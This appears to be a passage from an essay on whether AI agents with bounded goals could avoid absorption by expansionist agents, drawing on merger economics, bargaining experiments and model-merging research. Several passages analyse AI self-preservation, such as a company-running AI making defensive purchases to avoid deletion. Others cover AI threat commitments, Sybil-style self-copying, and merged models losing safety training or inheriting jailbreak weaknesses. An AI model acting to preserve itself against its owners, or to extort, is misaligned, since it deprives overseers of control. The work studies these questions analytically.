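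They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations do, mainly to prevent a catastrophic conflict between humans and AIs. Without such rights, they argue, each side does best by trying to disable the other first. With them, the two sides could make billions of ordinary exchanges, such as computing power for a cancer cure, and the expected gains from future trade would outweigh what either could seize by force. Courts could not enforce an agreement not to destroy each other in the same way, because the victim of a breach would no longer be there to bring a lawsuit.

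This protects a satiable agent less well than an active trader. A neighbour gives up little future trade by attacking an agent that has sold its surplus and wants nothing more. Such an agent mostly needs a right to have its ten units left alone. Salib and Goldstein are sceptical of purely protective rights, such as a right not to be shut down, because one side gains only what the other loses, and humans couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring them as AIs became more capable. The agent would be safer if it kept producing something to sell. Even an AI that was better at everything might leave lower-value tasks to others, since its time would be worth more elsewhere.

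Courts also need more power than the parties in order to enforce a deal. They could probably make a buyer keep its promises if it were one large agent among many, but not if it controlled 99% of all resources.

### Threats

Better enforcement would not always help, because a technology that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. Forethought expects superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible, and an agent might use a similar device to commit itself to a threat it would otherwise abandon.

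A satiable agent is easy to extort. Suppose its 500 units are safe until the expansionist agent commits to attacking it unless they reach a deal. The attack would ruin the satiable agent half the time, and the attacker would lose 50 units and gain nothing. If they bargain under that threat, Nash's solution leaves the satiable agent with 7.0 units, so it gives up 493 to avoid the attack. A victim with linear utility would give up 100.

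Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about threats for a broader reason, which is that on many moral views, bad outcomes count for more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce. If so, most of the value of the future could be lost even if people devote only a small share of resources to carrying out threats. Threats that nobody carries out could also do damage, because people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and so lose most of what they own to those who do. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires sacrifices. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe what could happen but don't estimate how often threats would be made or carried out. Little public research on the subject exists, partly because spreading knowledge of it could make threats more common.

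### Deals that can hold without an enforcer

The safest deals are complete as soon as they happen. A satiable agent can trade resources that add nothing to its security for something the other agent can't take back, such as a better method of encryption. It can also trade in small amounts for as long as both sides expect to keep trading. A value handshake might hold between near equals that watch each other throughout the construction of their shared successor.

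A contract to keep a warehouse stocked forever is much riskier, because the buyer could stop at any time. The earlier bets on whether resources would be plentiful have a similar flaw, since the loser has to pay after learning that it has lost. A bare promise not to attack is the weakest of all once the seller has given up its means of defence.

Without outside enforcement, then, a satiable agent would be wise to keep much of its surplus unless the buyer can pay in full beforehand. This makes a buyout less likely and somewhat supports coexistence at full size. But the surplus would consist mostly of weapons and fortifications, and a neighbour might feel it had to arm itself too. Powell notes that states may prefer to fight if deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

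## Economic models of when firms merge or hold out

When there are more than two agents, a sale also depends on what the others do. Economists have studied this with firms, and their models show why a merger that would make every owner richer can still fail to happen. Most of these obstacles depend on owners always wanting more money, so they may do less to protect a satiable agent from being absorbed than to protect an ordinary firm.

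### Why a merger can help the rivals who stay out

Suppose three identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to make while taking the others' output as given. The profit on each unit is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. Each firm makes 3 units, so the profit per unit is 12 − 9 = 3 and each firm earns 9.

If two of the three firms merge, two equal competitors remain. Each makes 4 units at a profit of 4 per unit and earns 16. The merging firms used to earn 18 between them, so they lose 2, while the outsider's profit rises from 9 to 16. Only a merger of all three raises the merging firms' combined profit. The single firm makes 6 units at a profit of 6 each and earns 36, compared with 27 before.

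Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, explain this result, now known as the merger paradox. If the outsider kept making 3 units, the merged pair would cut its output from 6 units to 4.5 and earn 20.25, a gain of 2.25. But the higher price leads the outsider to expand to 4 units, which lowers the pair's profit by 4.25. For identical firms with constant unit costs and a straight-line demand curve, any merger of fewer than 80% of the firms reduces their combined profit. With five firms, a merger of four exactly breaks even. The threshold is higher in larger industries, where a profitable merger needs at least 9 firms out of 10, or 92 out of 100.

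Cost savings can make smaller mergers profitable. In the three-firm example, the pair would gain if closing one of its two plants saved more than 2 in fixed costs, or if its cost per unit fell by 0.37. Martin Perry and Robert Porter (1985) modelled a related saving, where the merged firm can produce more cheaply than either did alone because it owns both firms' equipment. Salant and colleagues warn that such savings may still be too small to offset the outsiders' expansion.

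The paradox arises only if the outsider wants more profit. A satiable outsider content with a profit of 9 would have no reason to expand, so the other two would earn 20.25 by merging. The outsider could even cut its output to 1.8 units and still earn slightly more than 9, and the merged pair would then earn 26. Expansionist firms would therefore have more reason to merge if their remaining competitor were satiable, and that competitor would then face a larger rival.

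AI agents might also escape the paradox by making commitments. Salant and colleagues note that a merger never lowers the partners' combined profit if the merged firm sets its output first and the outsiders respond to it. The pair could commit to making 6 units, the same total as before the merger. The outsider would then do best to stay at 3, and the pair would earn 18 again. Human managers would find it hard to make such a commitment believable, but agents that could inspect each other's code might manage it.

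### Holding out for a better price

Even the merger of all three firms may not happen. Suppose one firm tries to buy the other two. If one of them sells, the other can refuse and earn 16 as the only remaining competitor. So the buyer would have to pay each of them 16, or 32 in total, and would keep only 4 of the 36, less than the 9 it already earns. With only two firms to begin with, the buyer could pay its rival 16 and keep 20. Kamien and Zang (1990), in *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition*, conclude that, under simplifying assumptions, a firm can monopolize an industry by buying its rivals only if there are relatively few of them.

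*Mergers for Monopoly* (Mackay, 1984) opens with the contrary claim that, without legal restraints, anyone could monopolize an industry by paying the sellers with a stake in the monopoly. In the example, an equal stake would be worth 12 to each owner. That is more than the 9 each gets without a merger, but each owner would still rather be the one who refuses and gets 16.

A buyer could overcome this with an offer that lapses unless both rivals accept. If either refused, all three would be left with 9, so each rival should accept 10, and the buyer would keep 16. The threat to walk away is believable because buying only one rival for 10 would leave the buyer with 6 rather than 9. Holding out could therefore be less effective among AIs that can easily make reliable contracts.

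A satiable agent is also less likely to hold out. If an income of 5 nearly satisfies it, it might prefer a guaranteed 6 to an uncertain 16. A buyer could then acquire two such rivals for 6 each, or 12 in total, and keep 24. But if the agent has an owner, the owner may well want the 16, which would protect the agent from a buyout better than its own limited goals would.

Shareholders can block a sale in a similar way. *Entry*, a textbook chapter (Rasmusen, 1999), sets out a 1980 model by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. Suppose shares in a badly run company are worth 30 and would be worth 40 under a new owner, who offers 35 per share if at least half the shareholders accept. Everyone would gain if the bid succeeded. But a small shareholder, whose decision doesn't affect the result, does better to refuse and keep a share that would be worth 40 after the takeover. If everyone reasons like this,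 the bid fails. Only an offer of 40 could succeed, and it would leave the bidder with no profit.

The problem is smaller when there are few shareholders. If nine people own one share each, five can agree to sell at slightly above the old price, because each knows the deal would fail if they refused. Bidders can also penalize refusal. In Rasmusen's example, the shares are again worth 30, and the bidder offers 10 for 51% of them and 5 for the rest, on condition that 51% accept. A shareholder who accepts loses nothing if the bid fails, and avoids being left with 5 if it succeeds. So they all accept, although they would have been better off if they had all refused.

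A satiable agent that needed 8 to cover its core would have an especially strong reason to accept, since 10 would be enough and 5 wouldn't. The shareholders in Grossman and Hart's model can hold out because the law lets them keep the full value of their shares after the takeover. An agent that refused to sell to a much larger neighbour might have no such guarantee.

### Buying rivals who come back

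A firm that buys its rivals may attract new ones that want to be bought. Rasmusen analysed this in *Entry for Buyout* (1988), and his textbook gives a numerical example in which a monopolist earns a profit of 999. A newcomer would have to spend 300 on capacity and would earn only 299 in competition, so it would stay out if it expected to compete.

Before the cost of capacity, the two firms would earn a total of 598 if they competed and 1,424 if the monopolist bought the newcomer. If they split the gain of 826 equally, the newcomer gets 299 + 413 = 712 for a business that cost it 300, and the monopolist is left with a profit of 412. The monopolist would have been better off if the law had forbidden the purchase, because the newcomer would then have stayed away. It can't deter the newcomer by threatening not to buy, because buying is the better choice once the newcomer has arrived. An AI that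 could bind itself never to buy might be able to keep the newcomer out.

AI agents seem well suited to this strategy because an agent could sell its business and then start a copy of itself as a new competitor. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect the supply of AI agents to be almost unlimited because software costs so little to copy. They also warn of Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. The buyer therefore might not know that its new competitor was the old seller.

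Cheap copying could make it less profitable to enter a market in order to be bought out. Rasmusen points out that a monopolist gains little by buying one newcomer if many others could take its place. The monopolist would therefore offer only a low price, and nobody would want to enter first. By the same reasoning, if anyone could copy an agent almost for free, a buyer would pay almost nothing to remove one.

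But the newcomer in the example needed 300 worth of capacity, and copying its software wouldn't make that capacity cheaper. Chips, land and power stations would remain scarce, so an expansionist agent would have more reason to buy those than agents. A satiable agent that sold all its resources but kept a copy of itself would have nothing to act with. It would also have little use for the 712, so repeated entry would appeal mainly to expansionist agents or to owners who wanted the money.

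Copying could also push satiable agents aside without any purchases. In Ely and Szentes (2024), *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, software divides each machine's output between new machines and goods for people. The new machines run the same software, apart from occasional small errors, so software that makes slightly more machines than it should spreads faster. If buyers can see exactly what the software does, they pay less for machines that run this version, and those machines eventually disappear.

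If buyers have only a noisy measure of performance, they miss the smallest deviations. Smaller deviations bring smaller advantages, but the market's ability to penalize them shrinks even faster. Unless the measure is perfect, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing. The model is highly simplified. Market prices are the only check on bad software, and a regulator might do better. Even so, satiable agents could be in danger, because they would presumably stop making copies once they had enough. The model's electricity supply is fixed and every machine needs some, so a satiable agent that had to buy its power might eventually be outbid.

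### Merging to avoid being bought

The models so far treat each firm as a single decision-maker that wants profit. *Eat or Be Eaten* (Gorton, Kahl and Rosen, 2006) models managers who also want to keep their jobs. These managers may buy another company just to make their own too large for anyone to buy.

Suppose three companies are worth 100, 70 and 40, and a company can only buy companies smaller than itself. There is a 40% chance that a change in technology will soon let the largest company double the value of whatever it buys. If the change doesn't come, any company that has been bought will become worthless. The manager of the middle company owns 5% of it. If he waits and the change comes, the largest company will buy his for 105. His stake will gain 1.75, but he will lose his job. If he buys the smallest company now, the combined company will be worth 110 and too large for anyone to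 buy, but there is a 60% chance that the 40 he spent will be lost.

In general, the manager makes this defensive purchase if

w > α[C₂/2 + C₃(1 − ρ)/ρ]

where w is what keeping his job later is worth to him, α is his share of the company, C₂ and C₃ are the values of the middle and smallest companies, and ρ is the chance that the technology changes. With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.05 × (35 + 60) = 4.75. A manager who values his job at 5 will therefore make a purchase that destroys 24 of value on average and also prevents the one merger that could have created some.

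One defensive merger can lead to another. In a version of the model with five companies of similar size, a purchase by one makes the others more likely targets. If the managers care enough about independence, the fourth-largest company buys the fifth and the second-largest buys the third, so the useful merger never takes place. In an industry dominated by one giant, no purchase can make the other companies safe, but some may still merge to become more attractive to the giant and sell at a better price.

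An AI that ran a company could be in much the same position as these managers, choosing what the company buys while the shareholders decide whether to sell it. A satiable AI could value independence at almost the maximum utility it can get, because a new owner might redirect or delete it. If it owned no shares, α would be zero, and under the formula it would favour a defensive purchase however little it valued independence.

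A group of agents with modest goals might therefore absorb one another out of fear, even though none of them had any use for the extra resources. Whether this made them safer would depend on the model's assumption that no company can buy a larger one. Gorton and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that the money would be hard to raise and that the buyer's managers might lose control. An expansionist agent that already held most of the world's resources would face neither problem. The model also assumes that managers always lose by being bought, but a satiable agent might welcome a buyer that reliably pursued the satiable agent's goal.

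### Whether AI makes firms larger

Companies also merge to save on the cost of dealing with each other. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that these transaction costs explain why firms exist. A firm does a job itself when that costs less than finding, paying and checking an outside supplier.

AI could lower the costs on both sides of this comparison. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents might learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor the results very cheaply. They expect this to change which jobs firms do for themselves. Dai's 2019 argument concerns the other side, since a workforce of identical, loyal AGIs would need much less supervision.

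Suppose a company can have its accounts done for the same basic fee by its own staff or by an outside firm. Supervising its staff costs an extra 8 and dealing with the outside firm costs an extra 10, so it uses its staff. If AI cuts these costs to 4 and 2, it will hire the outside firm. If the cost of supervision instead falls to 1, it will keep using its staff. Nobody yet knows which cost will fall further. In either case, there is less to gain by merging, because a merger can't save more than the cost of the contracts it replaces, and that cost has fallen from 10 to 2. If contracts between AIs became almost free, they would have almost no reason to merge to save on transaction costs.

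If the owner of a satiable agent sells it, the buyer would have to replace it with copies of the buyer's own AI to get the full savings from Dai's economies of scale. The agent would then be fully absorbed, even if it had been doing its job well.

The LessWrong essay *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* describes an extreme case of the argument from scale, in which everyone with money gives it to an equally capable AI agent with instructions to earn the highest possible return. In this scenario, the agent that grows fastest can copy itself whenever it needs more attention, so it never becomes too large to run well. It keeps buying or merging with competitors until one conglomerate owns everything worth owning.

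The essay doesn't explain how the conglomerate would deal with holdouts, and its conclusion depends on every investor wanting the highest return. An owner who wanted only a well-irrigated farm might refuse to sell at any price. According to one reply, the conglomerate's small shareholders should expect to lose everything in the long run, because the largest shareholders could change the law, charge monopoly prices or use force. A satiable agent that sold its resources for shares would face the same danger.

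Contracts may not become as cheap as the example supposes. Shahidi and colleagues, who set superintelligence aside, expect new costs even with more ordinary agents. When AI makes it easy to apply for jobs, for instance, employers receive so many applications that choosing between them becomes harder. Cheap negotiation also doesn't make a powerful neighbour keep its word, so merging could still be attractive where nobody enforces contracts. But a satiable agent that needs only a few deals, such as a yearly contract for a warehouse's electricity, would save very little by merging, even if each deal were expensive.

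## Experiments on mergers and bargaining, with people and with AI agents

Economic models of mergers mostly assume that owners want only profit and calculate correctly how to get it. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption by having participants run imaginary firms and paying them real money according to how well the firms do. The experimenters therefore control what each person gains by selling or refusing.

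### Refusing a profitable merger

Lindqvist and Stennek (2005), in *The Insiders' Dilemma*, found laboratory evidence of the problem that Kamien and Zang described, in which owners refuse a profitable merger because staying out pays even more. They also found, unexpectedly, that some mergers that should have gone ahead in theory did not, because they required an unequal split of the gains.

In the earlier three-firm example, sellers who wanted only profit would accept the all-or-nothing offer of 10 each, but a person might well refuse it after seeing that the buyer would get 16. An AI agent that only wanted a well-stocked warehouse wouldn't care how much the buyer made, unless it had learned a sense of fairness from human training data. Concern for fairness may therefore protect human owners from a buyout better than it would protect a satiable agent.

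Comparing themselves with rivals can also put buyers off. *Mergers, Mavericks, and Tacit Collusion* (Darai, Roux and Schneider, 2019) describes an experiment by Engel and Ockenfels in which an aggressive newcomer cut the profits of established firms but was not their main target for a buyout. This may be because the firm that paid for the buyout would have ended up worse off than its rivals, which would have benefited without paying.

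### Merging for an equal share

Darai and colleagues' own experiment largely removes both obstacles. Four participants each owned a firm selling the same product, which cost nothing to make. In each of 50 periods, every owner set a price from 0 to 100, and 300 simulated customers bought from whoever was cheapest. In the standard theory, even two firms would undercut each other until almost no profit was left, so an owner has little to gain by staying out while others merge. After periods 10, 20, 30 and 40, owners could offer to take over one another's firms. Anyone who accepted stopped playing but received an equal share of the combined firm's profits from then on.

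Darai and colleagues report that 19 of 23 markets ended in a monopoly, with one owner controlling all four firms, although the number of participants they list for this version would fill only 16 markets. The average price was 23 with four separate owners and 99 with one. At those prices, each original owner's average income rises from 1,725 to 7,425 units of experimental currency per period. Owners also made more offers when competition was fierce. Other things being equal, a market price 10 points lower went with about one extra offer each time the owners had a chance to merge.

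Owners who undercut the others received the most offers but were no more likely than anyone else to accept one. Darai and colleagues suggest this is because an owner can earn more by staying independent. If three firms have merged and the fourth can win all the customers at any price above 25, the fourth earns more than a quarter of what a monopoly would, so it does better to refuse. Owners did accept less often when they could expect higher profits on their own, but the statistical evidence for this is weak.

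In another version, seven groups could chat before each period. They used the chat to agree on prices, and nearly always charged the maximum of 100. Merging could hardly raise their profits, yet five of the groups still merged into a monopoly. Their most common reason was that the agreement might collapse in the final periods. The seller in the earlier example has the same worry about the last of its 49 lots. The other two groups never merged, and kept prices at the monopoly level throughout. The sample is small, but the result suggests that owners who can do well without merging may still merge if they don't trust each other to keep an agreement to the end.

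Merging was an easy way out of this problem because the experimenters guaranteed the payments, which agents without an outside enforcer couldn't count on.

The participants also had no reason to be satisfied with a modest income, since they earned a Swiss franc for every 5,000 units, with no upper limit. An owner who needed only 1,500 units per period might still have wanted to merge, because a share of a monopoly's profit is steady, while a competing firm earns nothing in any period when a rival undercuts it. But about 5% of the monopoly's profit would have been enough for this owner, and the rules provided 25%. Because the split had to be equal, buyers couldn't offer less to owners who would have accepted it.

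### Holding out when a buyer needs everyone

A developer who needs several neighbouring plots has to reach a deal with every owner, and any of them can hold out. Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues recreated this problem in the laboratory for *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (2009). Some groups bargained for a single round and others for several, and in some versions delay cost money.

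Cadigan and colleagues found that both people making offers and people receiving them took a tougher stance at the start when bargaining could last several rounds, though less so when delay was costly. But nearly all the exchanges in these longer games eventually went through, and the games were more efficient overall than single-round ones, whether or not delay had a cost.

Sellers can bargain harder and still be more likely to reach a deal if they have more rounds to do it in. Suppose a buyer needs three sellers, and each has a 60% chance of accepting in a single round. All three accept only 22% of the time. With five rounds, the sellers might bargain harder, so that each has only a 40% chance of accepting in any one round. The buyer would still get all three 78% of the time, as long as nobody who has accepted backs out.

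Stennek (2006), in *A New Perspective on Mergers and Acquisitions*, makes a similar argument about firms, that holding out may only delay a merger that reduces competition. Each firm waits, hoping that a rival will buy the target and raise prices across the industry, but if nobody else acts, one of them eventually makes the purchase, leaving too few competitors.

These findings suggest that most satiable agents would eventually sell if they were holding out only for a better price. But the laboratory sellers were bargaining over an exchange in which some price would leave everyone better off, and a satiable agent's core might have no such price. Suppose a buyer needs the agent's last ten units of land for a power station. Money is no use to the agent if it can't pursue its goal anywhere else, so more bargaining would help only if it gave the buyer time to find the agent an equally good site.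 If its land is safe, the agent also loses nothing by waiting, while an expansionist buyer loses output until it can build. Such a refusal could last much longer than the ones in the laboratory.

### What merged teams lose

Two agents that agree to merge might work less well together than they expected. Weber and Camerer, in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), tested this with students working in pairs. Both members of a pair had the same 16 pictures of office scenes. One, the manager, described eight of them in a set order, and the other had to pick them out. The faster they finished, the more both earned.

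Over 20 rounds, each pair developed a private shorthand. One pair first gave a long description of a picture of three people looking at graphs on two computers, and eventually just called it "PowerPoint". Another pair named a picture after a professor whose class they were both taking, because someone in it looked like him. The average time per round fell from 249 seconds to 48.

The experimenters then merged two pairs by having one take over the other. A manager from the acquiring pair described the pictures to both the manager's old partner and someone from the other pair, while the fourth person dropped out. In the first round after the merger, the average time jumped to 130 seconds. The newcomer took longest, but the old partner slowed down as well. Weber and Camerer ran this 11 times, and each time the merged team was slower in its first five rounds than the two pairs had been just before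 the merger. Teams of three that had worked together from the start were no slower than pairs, so team size doesn't explain the slowdown.

Much of the loss was temporary. In the last five of the ten rounds after the merger, the average time was 61 seconds, compared with 52 before it. The merged team also used three people for work that had taken four. Counting this saving, it did better than the separate pairs from its sixth round on. A firm that expected to last for years might reasonably accept a loss like this.

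The participants underestimated how long the merged teams would take, although they had the full record of both pairs' times and the person who dropped out could win up to $10 for an accurate forecast. They predicted an average of 69 seconds over the ten rounds, but the actual average was 86. Of 43 forecasts, 33 were too optimistic. People also tended to blame each other instead of the clash of shorthands. Those who had changed teams rated their old manager's competence at an average of 6.7 on a nine-point scale and their new manager's at 4.8.

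AI agents might avoid much of this. Dai imagined merging AIs handing over all their information, and a list of what each abbreviation means would take almost no time to send. Other differences, such as habits an agent has learned but cannot describe, could be harder to translate. A mistaken forecast would also matter more in a value handshake than it did in the laboratory, because the original agents would no longer exist by the time their successor turned out to work badly.

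If habits did clash, a satiable agent and its potential partner might decide that a value handshake wasn't worth the trouble. A firm that had just bought a satiable agent would have one more reason to replace it with a copy of the firm's own AI.

### Bargaining between AI agents

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) examines what could go wrong if shoppers and businesses let AI agents negotiate and make decisions for them. In the experiment, one language model acts for a buyer and another for a seller, and they negotiate the price of a real consumer product.

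Experiments like these are good for measuring differences in bargaining skill, because the experimenter can change the model while keeping the product and instructions the same. Suppose a seller will accept anything above $60 for a camera that is worth $100 to the buyer. If one model buys it for $65 and another pays $85, the $20 difference comes from the model. The second model's owner might never notice the extra $20, since the owner saw only one price and the camera was still worth $15 more than it cost.

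A satiable agent that bargained badly could lose its surplus in this way, through a long series of slightly poor deals rather than one buyout. Each deal would seem acceptable, and the losses would hardly matter to the agent until they reached its core. But poor terms wouldn't show that an agent was satiable, because an unskilled agent may get them however much it wants. To tell whether satiability or lack of skill was the cause, an experimenter would need to vary the agent's goal while keeping the model the same.

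That is difficult because the agents in *The Automated but Risky Game* bargain under instructions. An experimenter could tell a model that it needs only ten units and then offer to buy its other 490. A model that sold them cheaply might be following the instruction, and one that haggled might be copying people in its training data. A model with a stable bounded goal should make similar choices when the wording changes, when the offers become much larger, and over a long series of deals. The inconclusive trial with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that this could be a demanding test.

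Selling a camera also leaves both agents with the same goals and the same ability to trade again. An experiment on absorption would have to let an agent sell everything it needs to carry on, or hand control to a successor. The game that Darai and colleagues designed could be adapted for this. Four AI agents would each run a firm, and the experimenters would train some of them to value profit only up to a limit. The agents could then buy one another's firms for any agreed share of future profits, instead of an equal one.

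If the agents with limited goals sold for around 5% of the profits while the others held out for 25%, this would support the theory that agents with limited goals can be bought out for a small share. If both kinds sold on similar terms, bargaining habits from earlier training might affect the terms more than the limit on their goals does. The experimenters could also let the buyer decide after each sale whether to keep paying. Sellers that foresaw broken promises should then demand payment in advance or refuse to sell, and those that didn't could end up with nothing.

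## Experiments on combining the goals of AI models

A value handshake requires two utility functions that can be added together. Most AI agents today run on language models, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that such agents, unlike those in game theory, have no explicitly represented objective. Nobody can therefore extract an agent's goal and give it a weight in the sum. Dai's workaround is to isolate the parts of the networks that encode the goals, but this would work only if those parts encode something stable.

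### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for stable goals in 23 language models by asking each to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The pairs were drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility function to the answers. For the largest models, preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes had less than a 1% chance of being circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). When these models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

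The models' fitted utilities for different quantities of a good, such as human lives in a particular country, often closely followed a curve of the form a ln N + b, where N is the quantity. Each doubling adds the same amount of utility, so extra units are worth less and less, but there is no ceiling. By this measure the models were not satiable, although a curve fitted to a limited range of quantities can't rule out a ceiling further up. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, and a value handshake might involve such a reversal.

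Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that these preferences are as orderly as they look. Someone who would choose a holiday over a new bicycle should also choose a better holiday over the same bicycle. To test models for this consistency, they wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of 100 of the original outcomes, and compared all seven versions of each with 30 other statements. A consistent model should choose each stronger version at least as often as the one before it. On average, only 59.5% of the series passed. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on did best, at 80.1%.

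When the models compared two versions side by side, they picked the stronger one about 97% of the time. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.6% and 74.3%.

The test is harsh on small dips, since a single one fails a whole series even if the general trend is upward, as it usually was. But it also passes flat lines, and Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat, so part of its high score may come from choices that hardly responded to the changes. Even so, the results suggest that a utility function can fit a model's past choices well and still predict poorly what the model will do when the details change. That could be a problem for a merged successor, which would constantly face choices that its parents had never considered.

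A model's ranking of outcomes might also have little effect on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that such rankings exist. Across seven models, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices held back from the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was near the top of the model's ranking in some cases and near the bottom in others.

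AI judges who didn't know which entry was which preferred the one written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time. The models also did worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful. Consequences could therefore affect their effort, but their own rankings of the outcomes didn't. Adding two such rankings together would combine the models' stated preferences, but might not change how the successor behaves.

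### Four ways to combine two models

The simplest method is to average the models' parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how a network behaves. (Engineers also call them weights, but they are unrelated to the weights that two agents bargain over.) If a parameter is 0.8 in one model and 0.2 in the other, an equal merger sets it to 0.5. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) describes two refinements. Fisher merging estimates how much each parameter matters. TIES-merging discards small changes, then handles parameters that changed in opposite directions in different models.

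Averaging two models' parameters is different from averaging their goals. Suppose a tiny network has two parameters, a and b, and multiplies its input by a × b. If both parameters are 1 in one parent and −1 in the other, both parents behave identically, returning their input unchanged. But in the average both parameters are 0, so the successor returns zero whatever the input. Engineers usually avoid this by merging models trained from the same original, whose parameters are still close together. AIs built separately by rival companies, or on different planets like the ones in Alexander's story, would have no common original.

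*Rewarded soups* (2023) describes a method that trains copies of one model on different rewards, which are scores that training teaches a model to raise, and then interpolates between the copies' parameters. Engineers can try any mixture of the copies without training again. In tests on several large tasks, the method efficiently produced mixtures that were close to Pareto-optimal for the rewards. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a later version, Personalized Soups, that lets each user choose a mixture. Two agents could use the same approach to see how each mixture behaves and then bargain over the proportions.

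A third method, closer to Harsanyi's theorem, is to train a single successor on a weighted sum of two rewards. The parents have to agree on the weights and the normalization before training, and any later change means training again. AI companies have already mixed rewards for other reasons. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) note in *BioBlue* that a 2022 method for training AI assistants used a linear weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness.

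Mazeika and colleagues tried something similar with preferences. They simulated an assembly of citizens using profiles from US census data, then changed a model's utilities to match the assembly's choices. The model's political bias fell, and the change carried over to new scenarios. In effect, the model was given the combined preferences of many simulated people, with no guarantee that its original preferences would be given any weight.

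In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's answers. A student could learn from two teachers, but it might then miss a compromise that both would prefer. Suppose one teacher values outcomes X, Y and Z at 1, 0.7 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.7 and 1. The first always picks X and the second always picks Z, so a student that copies both equally often will pick X half the time and Z half the time, which is worth 0.5 to each teacher on average. A successor that maximized the sum of their utilities would always pick Y, worth 0.7 to each, even though neither teacher ever picked it.

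Ajavi and colleagues conjecture that distillation might at least make a model's preferences more consistent, because GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4. Their conjecture concerns a student model with only one teacher.

### Which traits survive

Researchers have studied model merging mostly as a way to combine skills, and have worried that merged models might lose their safety training. A 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues, cited in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), states this worry in its subtitle, "One bad model spoils the bunch". Later results suggest that a trait is fairly likely to survive merging when both parent models have it, and much less likely when only one does.

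*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five models, each trained on a different task, in all ten possible pairs. The parent models came from models with safety training, and the merged models still complied with almost no harmful requests when nobody tried to trick them. But they inherited weaknesses from the model their parents had in common.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to behave as an assistant, with a version of the same model trained further to follow instructions. The researchers varied the mixture from 10% to 90% for two model families, Gemma and Qwen. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test for toxic text fell until they levelled off at around the base model's score, between about 43% and 60%. Knowledge of hazardous subjects hardly changed, with Qwen scoring 60–62% throughout.

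Both parents presumably had the knowledge, so averaging preserved it. The safer behaviour came from only one parent and faded, apparently before that parent's share reached zero. A satiable agent's narrow goal, such as keeping a warehouse stocked, would also come from only one parent, so it could have almost no effect on the successor even if the agent supplied a substantial part of the successor's parameters.

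Losses can also be hard to notice. *AlignMerge* (2025) found that plain merging sometimes produced answers that had drifted from those of the safety-trained parent but were not toxic enough for ordinary filters to flag. Its method, which limits how far the merged model can move from that parent's safe behaviour, kept the answers much closer. The method resembles the earlier proposal to give a bounded goal priority up to a threshold, and it requires the parents to agree beforehand on whose trait to protect.

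When the parent models' traits conflict, one may overwrite the other in the merged model. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* describes refusal overwriting recognition, and the 2024 work on safety patching found that existing merging methods didn't resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and not refusing too much. Removing one trait cleanly is also hard. According to the 2026 survey, subtracting a bias aggressively often makes the model less fluent and worse at its tasks, while subtracting it cautiously may leave the bias in place. Dai's proposal depends on separating an AI's goals from the rest of its network, and these results suggest that present techniques can't do so reliably.

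### Drift from limited targets

An agent might also lose a bounded goal without merging with another agent. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per model. In one, the model had to harvest a resource that regrew. In two others, it had to keep one or two quantities near a target despite random changes, as a body regulates its temperature. In the last, it had to divide up to ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, and it lost points if their totals diverged. At every step, the model saw its full history and a separate score for each objective.

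Both models nearly always managed the single target. With two targets, they often began well and then drove one quantity far past its limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept raising its consumption of the second resource by five units at a time and finished 10,978 units above a target of 100. In the harvesting task, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, while GPT-4o mini took too little and fell into repetitive cycles.

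In one run of the task with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku had brought the two totals almost level by the seventh step, at 149 and 151. It soon began putting all ten units into the first goal and did so until the end, finishing with 1,076 and 154. Performance improved when the instructions explicitly mentioned the need for balance, but some runs still failed.

It is unclear how common these failures were, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish annotated examples and raw data but no overall failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online account of the work, that averages would hide failures that begin at different steps and affect different objectives. Some runs succeeded to the end, but models that went wrong usually didn't recover. Both models tested are small and date from 2024, and current ones may do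 much better.

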